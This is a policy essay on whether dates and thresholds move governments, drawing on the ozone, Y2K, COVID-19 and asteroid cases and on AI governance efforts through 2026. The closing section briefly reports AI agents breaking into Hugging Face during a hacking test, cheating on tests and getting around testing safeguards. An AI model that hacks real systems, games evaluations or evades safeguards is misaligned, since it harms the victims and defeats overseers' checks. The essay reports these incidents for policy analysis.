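Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later.

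The negotiators set dated limits on the chemicals, measured against each country's production and consumption in 1986. They did not try to name a level of ozone loss at which danger begins. Industrialised countries first had to return to the 1986 level, although under UNEP's *Article 2A* they could produce up to 10% more, mainly to supply poorer countries. In the original text, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990), the limit fell to 80% of the 1986 level from July 1993 and to 50% from July 1998. Because the baseline was in the past, as with the 1967 cut-off for nuclear weapons, no country could gain by expanding production or consumption during the talks.

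The protocol also had a procedure for changing the dates. Expert panels would review the science, technology and economics at least every four years. Members could then speed up the cuts by consensus or, if that failed, by a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of consumption. The new dates would bind every member about six months later, without further ratification. Governments had revised the protocol at five meetings by 2000, according to UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2000). The first revision, in London, replaced the original steps for CFCs with earlier ones (reprinted by the US Marine Mammal Commission).

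| Meeting | When industrialised countries had to cut CFCs by at least half | When they had to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | July 1998 | No date |
| London, 1990 | January 1995 | January 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | January 1994 (a cut of 75%) | January 1996, with a few exemptions |

In five years, governments went from promising to halve CFCs by 1998 to promising to end them by 1996. With climate targets, governments instead postponed the start of the cuts. One reason for the difference is that substitutes for CFCs became available quickly. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped most of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986 as treaty talks advanced. In March 1988 a panel of scientists organised by NASA reported that ozone was thinning over much of the northern hemisphere. Within two weeks DuPont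 announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The protocol had not yet taken effect and required only a halving, so the 1998 date alone cannot explain DuPont's decision. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that countries' cuts before the protocol took effect were broadly what they would have made anyway out of self-interest. Their argument is weaker for the years after 1990, when the cuts were much deeper and extended to countries that had made few of their own. It also does not explain why substitutes arrived when they did. A chemical company has little reason to build a factory for a more expensive refrigerant unless it expects the law to remove the cheaper one, and a dated limit lets it estimate roughly when the market will appear. The dates and the substitutes therefore reinforced each other, and their effects cannot be neatly separated.

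The Montreal Protocol also used trade rules to press countries to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the protocol within a year of its taking effect, and later had to stop exporting to them as well. Countries that stayed out therefore lost more trade with each new member. The protocol took effect only once at least 11 states, accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the first members knew they would not be acting alone. The trade restrictions are close to what Barrett and Dannenberg recommend, because the penalty does not depend on anyone knowing where the danger begins.

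Poorer countries had less reason to join, because exclusion would hurt them less and the cuts would hurt them more. China and India used few CFCs per person but expected to need hundreds of millions of refrigerators. The protocol gave developing countries an extra ten years, but that did not persuade either of them to join. In London in 1990, industrialised countries agreed to finance a new fund to cover the additional cost of switching from CFCs. The fund would have $160 million for its first three years, and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

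The London meeting also set the first date for ending CFCs, so even a detailed history can't fully separate the effect of the date from the effect of the fund. But the dates had not been enough to bring in China and India, and the fund addressed the objection both had raised. The dates probably did more for the companies and governments already in the protocol, which then knew how fast they had to move.

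The protocol's members have since eliminated about 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. In 2018, however, atmospheric monitoring showed that somebody was still producing a banned CFC, and researchers traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

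### Y2K: a deadline that nobody could postpone

The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, arose because many programs saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. A program that calculated ages by subtraction would compute 00 − 40 for somebody born in 1940 and get −40 instead of 60. Similar errors could affect interest payments, pensions, stock control and some industrial equipment.

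The Y2K deadline, 1 January 2000, was a fixed date that no summit had chosen or could move. Everyone knew it, and any organisation could test its own systems by setting their clocks forward. An organisation that repaired its systems kept most of the benefit, so Y2K was not much of a prisoner's dilemma. Governments needed to cooperate mainly because banks, airlines and telephone networks exchange data across borders, so a failure in one country could disrupt another.

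Serious international work on Y2K began only about 18 months before January 1, 2000. According to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the US Senate's special committee on Y2K, the UN passed a resolution in June 1998 encouraging cooperation, and the World Bank ran seminars in developing countries between June and October, offering grants and a toolkit. The UN later brought representatives from nearly 100 countries to New York. In early 1999 it set up the International Y2K Cooperation Center in Washington with World Bank funding. The center connected national coordinators with each other and collected reports on their progress, but it could not order repairs.

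On 4 January 2000, Bruce McConnell, director of the International Y2K Cooperation Center, asked coordinators on a conference call about serious problems. *IYCC Conference Call (5)* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2000) records that 142 countries had sent in status reports and that only two outages had come up. In one, a temperature gauge failed at an aluminium facility in Venezuela and staff had to run the process by hand. A month later, the center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) described many faults around the world with limited effects.

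The US Commerce Department estimated American spending on Y2K repairs at about $100 billion, and estimates for the world ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion, although some of this paid for new equipment that organisations would have bought anyway. The department did not predict a collapse. In his foreword to a report by Brown and Campbell (1999), one of its senior officials compared Y2K to a tangled shoelace for a world-class marathon runner.

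McConnell credited the quiet outcome to millions of officials, managers and technicians who had "averted that crisis" (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000). The Senate committee agreed, titling its final report *Y2K Aftermath – Crisis Averted*. Sceptics pointed to Italy, Russia and other countries that had started late, spent much less and come through about as well. Many small businesses and schools in the United States had also done little. The Australian economist John Quiggin later argued that English-speaking countries had overreacted, and that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever failed. He also thought officials had reason to overspend, because people would blame them for a failure but not for unnecessary repairs.

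Defenders of the spending have three main replies. Countries that prepared little often depended less on computers. The center had made this point before the date, citing "the limited use of digital controls in most infrastructures" as a reason to expect only moderate trouble, E-Commerce Times reported. Late starters could also install corrected software that suppliers had developed for earlier customers. And some errors took time to surface. In early 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome.

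The sceptics are probably right that some of the Y2K money was wasted, particularly on equipment that did little with dates. But comparing countries can't show that the repairs as a whole were unnecessary, because the countries that spent less had different systems and benefited from other people's work. A better test would compare similar systems that some organisations had repaired and others had not. The official reviews aren't conclusive either, because the bodies that declared success had also organised or promoted the effort.

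Y2K shows that a fixed date can focus work across the world, at least when each organisation expects to suffer from its own neglect. It is weaker evidence that announcing a date would help, because the pressure came from the risk that software would fail on 1 January 2000, which a government would have faced even if it had ignored the UN's resolution.

### The alarm of 30 January 2020

Under the International Health Regulations, which are legally binding, WHO can declare an epidemic a Public Health Emergency of International Concern, the highest alarm that existed in 2020. Countries must assess urgent events within 48 hours and notify WHO within another 24 if an event might qualify. An event might qualify if it meets at least two of four conditions: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it has a significant risk of spreading internationally, and it has a significant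 risk of leading to travel or trade restrictions. WHO's director-general then decides whether to declare an emergency, after a committee of experts gives its advice.

These conditions have no numerical thresholds, so experts can disagree about what counts as "serious" or "significant", as they did in January 2020. On 20 January, China publicly confirmed that the new coronavirus was passing between people. The committee met on 22 and 23 January, as China locked down Wuhan, and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. It met again a week later, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on 30 January. By then there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China.

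The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), a review commissioned by WHO's members, concludes that the outbreak had probably met the conditions for declaring an emergency by 22 January, about eight days before the declaration. The committee had said that countries could still interrupt the spread of the virus if they found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts. Most governments still took no forceful action until March, a much longer delay, and the panel calls February 2020 "a lost month".

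WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December and alerted every government on 5 January, so lack of information was not the main obstacle. According to the panel, governments failed to act because they did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences remained uncertain. The second explanation fits the theory of cooperation under uncertainty, though a government that acted early would also have protected its own population.

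The declaration required very little of governments. The committee recommended no travel restrictions, and the panel complains that the health regulations emphasise actions countries should avoid more than actions they should take. No government had promised to open testing centres, release money or stop large gatherings once WHO declared an emergency. Reaching the threshold triggered only a warning, and each government still had to decide how to respond.

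Many people called on WHO to use the word "pandemic", which had no definition in the regulations and no legal effect. WHO used it on 11 March, 41 days after declaring the emergency, when there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. Governments then took much stronger action, but this should not be credited to the word, because hospitals in some countries were already filling up and governments could see what was happening to their neighbours.

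The countries that did well early on had usually prepared in other ways. The panel studied 28 countries and found that China, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam all tried aggressively to contain the virus. In East and Southeast Asia, the 2003 SARS epidemic had led governments to set up clear chains of command for the next outbreak. A few countries acted before confirming any cases. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which governments and charities had founded in 2017 to pay for vaccine research, began backing COVID-19 vaccines on 20 January, when the world had fewer than 600 cases. It already had the money and the mandate to act without waiting for the declaration.

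### Negotiating after the pandemic

In June 2024, governments amended the health regulations to add a higher level of alarm, a "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The change took effect in most countries in September 2025. WHO can now declare a higher level of alarm than it could in January 2020, but governments still decide most of their own response. The United States rejected the amendments and says its withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement described below.

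A second set of talks sought a new treaty, the pandemic agreement. In December 2021 governments gave themselves until May 2024 to finish it. They missed that deadline, extended it by a year and met the new one, adopting the agreement on 20 May 2025. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) explains that the agreement won enough support only because countries postponed the most contentious details.

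Those details concern an exchange of pathogen samples and data for access to vaccines. Richer countries want laboratories everywhere to share samples and genetic data on new pathogens quickly, as Chinese scientists did in January 2020, so that companies can start work on vaccines. Poorer countries have shared information before and then waited for vaccines while rich countries bought enough to cover their own people several times over, so they want guaranteed access before they agree to share. The agreement sets a target for participating manufacturers to give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Countries still have to settle which manufacturers count as participating and whether companies must sign a contract before they can use the data.

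Negotiators were supposed to settle this in an annex by May 2026, but they missed the date and extended the talks by a year. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reports that some delegations at a September round saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, and describes the slow pace more favourably than WHO does. Another two weeks of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. Governments still aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* reports that countries cannot start considering whether to ratify the agreement until they adopt the annex.

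Tedros told delegates in November, "The deadline is not May. The deadline is the next pandemic," Rebel News reported. Nobody knows when the next pandemic will come, so that deadline puts little pressure on a negotiator who can win better terms by waiting. The scheduled assembly dates have had more effect, because diplomats had to bring something to each assembly, and they brought the parts they already agreed on. A deadline can therefore produce a signed document without resolving the dispute that made the document necessary.

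### A 1% chance of impact

Space agencies agreed in advance on numerical thresholds for raising an alarm about an asteroid. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) connects observatories that track asteroids, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together the agencies that might have to deflect one. Both grew out of UN recommendations. They proposed three thresholds in *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN)* (2017).

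The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) would issue a warning if an asteroid larger than 10 metres had more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Countries should start preparing on the ground if the chance exceeded 10%, the asteroid was larger than 20 metres and the impact was less than 20 years away. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) should start planning possible space missions if the chance exceeded 1%, the asteroid was larger than 50 metres and the impact was less than 50 years away.

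The two groups described the 1% threshold as a compromise between alarming people too easily and warning them too late, and as a figure that governments and the public could understand. No physical danger begins at that level. The groups based the 20-metre limit on experience, since an object of about 18 metres had exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and done a surprising amount of damage.

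The first test came almost eight years later. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and the chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1% a month later. Three centres in the United States and Europe calculated the probability independently, and once their results agreed, IAWN issued its first formal warning on 29 January 2025. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave a probability of 1.3% and estimated the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres, large enough to cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The possible impact points ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. The UN's space office sent the warning to UN member states.

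The impact probability kept rising for another three weeks and then fell sharply, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% |
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| Early February | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
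| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 23 February | 0.004% |

This rise and fall is normal for an asteroid that will miss Earth. In a simplified example, astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is on that line and is about 13,000 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%, although the asteroid has not changed course. Further observations shorten the line until Earth is no longer on it, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

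In its first warning, IAWN told governments that the probability of an impact might climb to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely fall below 1%. According to IAWN's *20th Steering Committee Meeting* (2025), the experts decided in early February, before they knew which way the probability would go, to send another notice if it exceeded 10%, if it fell below 1%, or if it was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in April. They sent the all-clear on 24 February.

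The space agencies did not begin planning a mission. They judged it too early because the asteroid might have been smaller than the 50 metres their threshold required, according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025). The James Webb Space Telescope later put its diameter at about 60 metres, give or take 7, according to IAWN's *2024 YR4*. If the probability of impact had still been above 1% then, the agencies would have had to start planning. By that time, telescopes on the ground were about to lose sight of the asteroid until June 2028, four and a half years before the possible impact. The Webb telescope measured its position again in February 2026, which ruled out a collision with the Moon, but waiting for that measurement would have taken most of a year that the agencies could have spent preparing a spacecraft.

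The warning system worked for asteroid 2024 YR4, but it only required observatories to spend telescope time, officials to hold meetings and the UN to send a notice. Nobody had to pay for a spacecraft or evacuate a city. Governments might find it much harder to agree on a deflection, because a failed attempt could move the point of impact from one country to another. SMPAG's legal working group was still preparing a report on who would have a duty to act and who would be liable for the damage.

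### What separates the four cases

A precise number helped the asteroid experts act without a dispute over whether to raise the alarm, whereas such a dispute delayed WHO's committee by a week. But that week was a small part of the delay in 2020. Governments would probably have hesitated in February even with a numerical threshold, because the next step was expensive and they had not agreed to take it. The asteroid system avoids this problem at first because a 1% chance of impact triggers only inexpensive actions, and more expensive preparations wait until the evidence is stronger. Proposals to convene states when AI reaches a threshold resemble that inexpensive first step.

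The ozone cuts were also costly, and governments achieved them by agreeing on what each country had to do, giving industry time to adapt and paying countries that could not afford the change. Y2K needed less of this because organizations that neglected the problem risked failures in their own systems. Four well-known cases can't establish a rule, and each had advantages unrelated to its date or threshold, such as the small number of companies that made CFCs. Still, the asteroid warning is the clearest case of a declaration changing what people did, with officials following steps they had written down years before.

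| Case | Could people measure the line? | Did crossing it harm everyone? | Had states agreed on the action in advance? | What did action cost? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Yes, in tonnes of chemicals produced and used by a set date | Yes, gradually | Yes, with a procedure for tightening it | Moderate, lower as substitutes improved, with a fund for poorer countries | Near-complete phase-out; ozone layer recovering |
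| Y2K | Yes, exactly | Mainly organisations with faulty systems and those that relied on them | No, but each organisation had its own reason to act | An estimated $300–600 billion worldwide | Few serious failures; dispute over how much of the work was necessary |
| COVID-19 | Only by expert judgement | Yes, though unequally | Only the procedure for raising the alarm | Very high, and uncertain when governments had to decide | Most governments waited until March 2020 |
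| Asteroid 2024 YR4 | Yes, as a probability that three centres calculated | No, only places near the point of impact | Yes for warnings and planning, but not for deflection | Very little | Warning, further observations and an all-clear within four weeks |

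## Have dates and deadlines set for AI moved governments?

People who set dates for AI have mostly had no existing agreement on how to respond, and have hoped that setting a date would persuade governments to make one. The asteroid observatories, by contrast, had agreed what to do about a 1% chance of impact years before anyone discovered 2024 YR4.

### The six-month pause

The best-known early attempt was an open letter of March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Tegmark helped found. Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the signatories asked every AI lab to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the main developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio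 and Elon Musk.

No major developer announced a pause. Musk registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter, and Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, so OpenAI may have come close to doing what the signatories wanted. But he also complained that they had missed the technical details, and nothing suggests that OpenAI changed its plans because of the letter. Outsiders could not have verified a pause, because OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4 and the signatories had not explained how to measure "more powerful".

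Governments did not impose a moratorium either. At a US Senate hearing that May, the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said that America's rivals would not wait. The letter did get politicians' attention, though. In April, a group of members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law published a reply. They considered parts of the letter alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they asked the American president and the head of the European Commission to call a summit.

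Britain hosted a summit that November, at which 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The letter was only one possible cause of the summit. Millions of people had started using ChatGPT, and in May hundreds of scientists and executives had compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Even if the letter helped bring about the summit, it did not produce the six-month pause it had asked for.

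Guterres, in *Sustained, Structured Conversation around Risks, Challenges, Opportunities of Artificial Intelligence Vital*, told the British summit that "we are playing catchup". Three years later, in Barbados, he said much the same about governments. In May 2024, leading AI researchers judged that governments' first guidelines fell far short given the rapid progress many experts expected, according to the University of Oxford (2024).

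Later appeals from within the industry dropped the demand for an immediate pause. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI proposed an international organisation in June 2026 that could coordinate a slowdown "when needed", a week after Anthropic wrote that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible. The employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 asked the US government to help develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Such a request is easier to agree to because nobody has to stop anything yet, but it also leaves open who would decide when to slow down.

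### Forecasts meant to create urgency

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that he still expected AGI around 2030 and now thought 2029 possible. He had just told Google's developer conference that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", the start of a period in which AI transforms the world faster than people can follow. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he said he used such "a little bit provocative" terms partly to make governments, economists and the public prepare more urgently.

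Hassabis presented 2030 as the date he expected and explained only his choice of words. Some people have wrongly retold this as an admission that he chose the date for effect. If forecasters did adjust their dates to pressure governments, officials would have good reason to discount the next forecast.

The most influential date of 2025 came from *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published that April. *AI 2027* describes, month by month, how a company might automate its own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of its endings, AI kills nearly everyone. The US vice president, JD Vance, said in an interview that May that he had read it. But when asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, he said he did not know, because China might carry on.

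Other officials used forecasts that advanced AI was near to argue for more AI. At a budget conference in May 2025, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, argued for a more flexible EU budget. She said AI might approach human reasoning the following year, although people had previously expected this around 2050. Researchers later asked her to withdraw the claim after it emerged that the Commission had relied largely on statements by the heads of AI companies. That November, the Commission proposed postponing parts of the EU's AI law.

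In the United States, Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. It recommended more government testing of AI systems, but also 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. In June, its co-founder Jack Clark repeated the forecast to a House committee, at a hearing whose title included the words "Why U.S. AI Must Lead". An official commission on relations with China had already advised Congress to fund a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. This fits the theory that a threshold can become a goal that countries race to reach, since a government that believes AGI is two years away has less time to negotiate a treaty and more reason to build data centres.

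Congress has taken AGI seriously without adopting anyone's date for its arrival. In December 2025 it ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI, by April 2026. The committee's tasks include working out how the technology might develop. This is an ordinary deadline for a department that has to obey, and legislators didn't need to agree on when AGI will arrive to set it.

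Officials who oppose regulation have used forecast dates too. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to some disappointment, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved. One disappointing release was weak evidence against imminent AGI, since none of the prominent forecasts had named August 2025. But when a warning rests on a date, opponents can respond this way whenever progress seems to slow.

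In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies and governments coordinate a slowdown. Altman and Musk also called for slower development, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg did not join them. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reports two leaders' responses that week. Guterres said that warnings from people on the front line of the technology could not be ignored. President Trump called the threat that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a conspiracy. Both leaders were responding to the danger and the proposed slowdown, and neither seems to have cared much about a particular year.

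### Red lines by the end of 2026

Unlike forecasters, the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines set governments a deadline, urging them to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to make these "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate, announced the appeal at the UN in September 2025, according to a press release from the French Center for AI Safety (2025). Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that more than 200 people signed it, including ten Nobel Prize winners, two former heads of state and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

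Governments therefore had about 15 months. The Council of Europe had taken about two years to negotiate its AI convention, which largely leaves enforcement to its members.

The organisers named dangers such as engineered pandemics and loss of human control, but deliberately left specific red lines out of the text. They thought a dedicated negotiation should settle the exact wording. They were also unsure what it should be, considered some versions harmful, and feared that including a specific red line would break up the coalition. Separately, they gave examples of red lines, including bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on systems that copy or improve themselves without permission.

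The organisers proposed a deadline for red lines without specifying the lines, for much the same reason that Nardo had proposed a number without specifying a policy. But a date alone gives governments much less to agree on than a number does. Two ministers could both promise red lines by the end of 2026, one thinking of a ban on superintelligence and the other of a ban on fake videos. The signatories may not have agreed on what the red lines should be either.

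Supporters reply that a threshold can be somewhat arbitrary and still work. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations set a maximum acceptable probability of disaster, and nobody claims that the danger begins exactly at that level. An expert body could do the same for AI and revise the figure as the science improved. The 150-kiloton limit and the 1% asteroid threshold support this argument, since neither marks a natural boundary. But in both cases the parties decided to have a limit before they chose its value.

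*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on an OECD website after the call, explains how negotiators might define a line. They would first agree on which behaviour is clearly acceptable and which is clearly unacceptable, then use case studies to narrow the grey area in between. A ban on unauthorised self-copying should be fairly easy to define this way, because people can identify the act. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, because an AI system that looks for a faster source of information is acquiring resources but may only be doing what its user asked.

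Enforcement could be harder still. The proposal would require developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross a line, even when users try to trick them. The same article says of developers of current language models that "probably they cannot" do this. If so, a government that strictly enforced the rule would have to keep some of its leading companies' products off the market. That would give the United States or China a good reason to avoid the negotiation, however much time was allowed for it.

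With about five weeks left, governments have not reached the agreement the organisers wanted and do not appear close to one. In February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration in Delhi calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. It contained no concrete commitments to regulate the technology, according to The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Brookings reports that leaders at the G7 summit in June had lunch with AI executives and adopted nine declarations, one of them on protecting children online. A UN summit in July led to a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

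The organisers did win a great deal of press coverage, which they consider worthwhile even if governments never adopt the policy. The call may also have made it more normal for politicians to talk about limits. But attracting attention was the easiest step between a declaration and changed conduct, and the deadline does not seem to have led governments to hold talks.

### A treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026

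The UN's deadline on autonomous weapons was much more specific, and diplomats already had a forum in which to meet it. News reports from Geneva in November 2026 described it as a deadline for starting negotiations, but *A New Agenda for Peace*, Guterres's policy brief of July 2023, had originally recommended that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument". It would ban weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and would regulate all other autonomous weapons. In October 2023, Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to launch negotiations and finish them by 2026.

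The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times reflects both versions of the deadline. It describes a 2026 deadline for launching negotiations, but also quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, on Guterres's hopes for a binding deal this year. States have missed both the weaker deadline, for starting negotiations, and the original one, for finishing a treaty.

States never adopted Guterres's deadline. In November 2023, members of the weapons convention gave a group of experts until the convention's 2026 review conference to draw up elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The convention holds a review conference every five years, so diplomats would have faced a decision in 2026 whatever Guterres had said. He probably chose the year partly for that reason.

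Support for action was growing. In the UN General Assembly, 152 countries voted in December 2023 for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, and 166 voted for another a year later. Before the Geneva conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a set of rules. Campaigners said that most countries supported work towards a treaty, and they accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Because the convention's members decide by consensus, the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord until 2028.

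The deadline put pressure on states that were already seeking a treaty, but those that wanted to avoid restrictions could wait for it to pass. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, had already agreed to destroy their stockpiles before their deadlines became relevant. A deadline can make a state act faster on something it has agreed to do, but it has little effect on a state that benefits from delay and can veto the outcome.

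Countries that want rules could negotiate elsewhere, as campaigners and sympathetic governments did with landmines in the 1990s and cluster munitions a decade later, when members of the same convention could not agree to ban them. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. Nakamitsu urged countries to start work as early as the following Monday, which suggests that the new 2028 date is not all that matters and that a smaller group might get further by ignoring the official timetable.

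### A year to agree a framework

That Monday, Guterres opened the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados with his one-year deadline for a framework on AI risk. The Times of Israel (2026) reported that he wanted the framework to have "independent and credible oversight". By the end of the day, according to dpa-AFX, the hosts were asking states only to begin discussions.

Guterres may have meant both, since states have to start talking before they can finish. But if states have met several times by November 2027 without agreeing on anything, they will have satisfied the appeal at the close but missed the deadline in the opening speech.

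The "framework" would also be more modest than it sounds. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the summit that it would be a structure to help countries build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. In his speech, Guterres proposed common terminology, comparable safety assessments and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). States could plausibly agree on these in a year, because none of them requires a government to stop a company from building anything.

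The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. According to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, the hosts' closing declaration is a political appeal with no firm financial commitments, and there is no evidence that Washington or Beijing will support it. Guterres also wants a fund of about $3 billion to help poorer countries develop AI expertise, but the declaration names no donors. By contrast, governments had agreed to pay specific sums into the fund that brought China and India into the ozone agreement.

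Many poorer countries need that expertise before they can apply any framework. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted more immediate measures, saying that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank and that her government should be able to switch off the systems it buys. A country could put such terms in its purchasing contracts without waiting for the rest of the world, though a small country has limited power to insist on them.

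It is too early to call the Bridgetown deadline a failure, but no state has yet promised to meet it, and no conference is scheduled at which states would have to explain missing it. The Montreal Protocol's dates did not have this practical weakness.

### What prompted the moves of September 2026

While these deadlines were having little visible effect, governments became much more active for other reasons. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Other companies disclosed similar break-ins over the following weeks.

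American state legislators reacted first. On 3 September, the lead sponsors of several state AI laws wrote in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking real companies "should serve as a warning shot to us all". They said the reports had highlighted the question of how to protect the public.

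On 21 September, Stubb and Støre, the leaders of Finland and Norway, launched a statement signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems. They also cited warnings from scientists and executives that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. They did not name a year for human-level AI or set a deadline for governments.

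Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that the two organisers were responding to concerns from representatives of AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman*, relaying a report by Politico, says that the organisers pointed to the Hugging Face attack to show why action was urgent. These explanations are compatible, since executives had been warning about AI for years and after July could point to an actual incident.

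The leaders' most ambitious proposal was an international institution that could, among other things, convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The Hindustan Times noted that they did not specify the thresholds. Stubb preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN but would not insist on it, because he did not want anyone to reject the idea merely because of the UN. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. By the Bridgetown summit, 32 states and the European Commission had signed.

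The United States and China also agreed to talk. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before their leaders met in September, attributed AI's place at the top of the agenda to concerns about catastrophic risk. After the meeting, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on advanced AI. A channel for incidents is useful mainly to governments that expect more of them, so the summer's events are a more likely motive than a forecast of AGI. But the two governments committed only to communicate, and they would want to avoid a crisis even without an agreed threshold or date.

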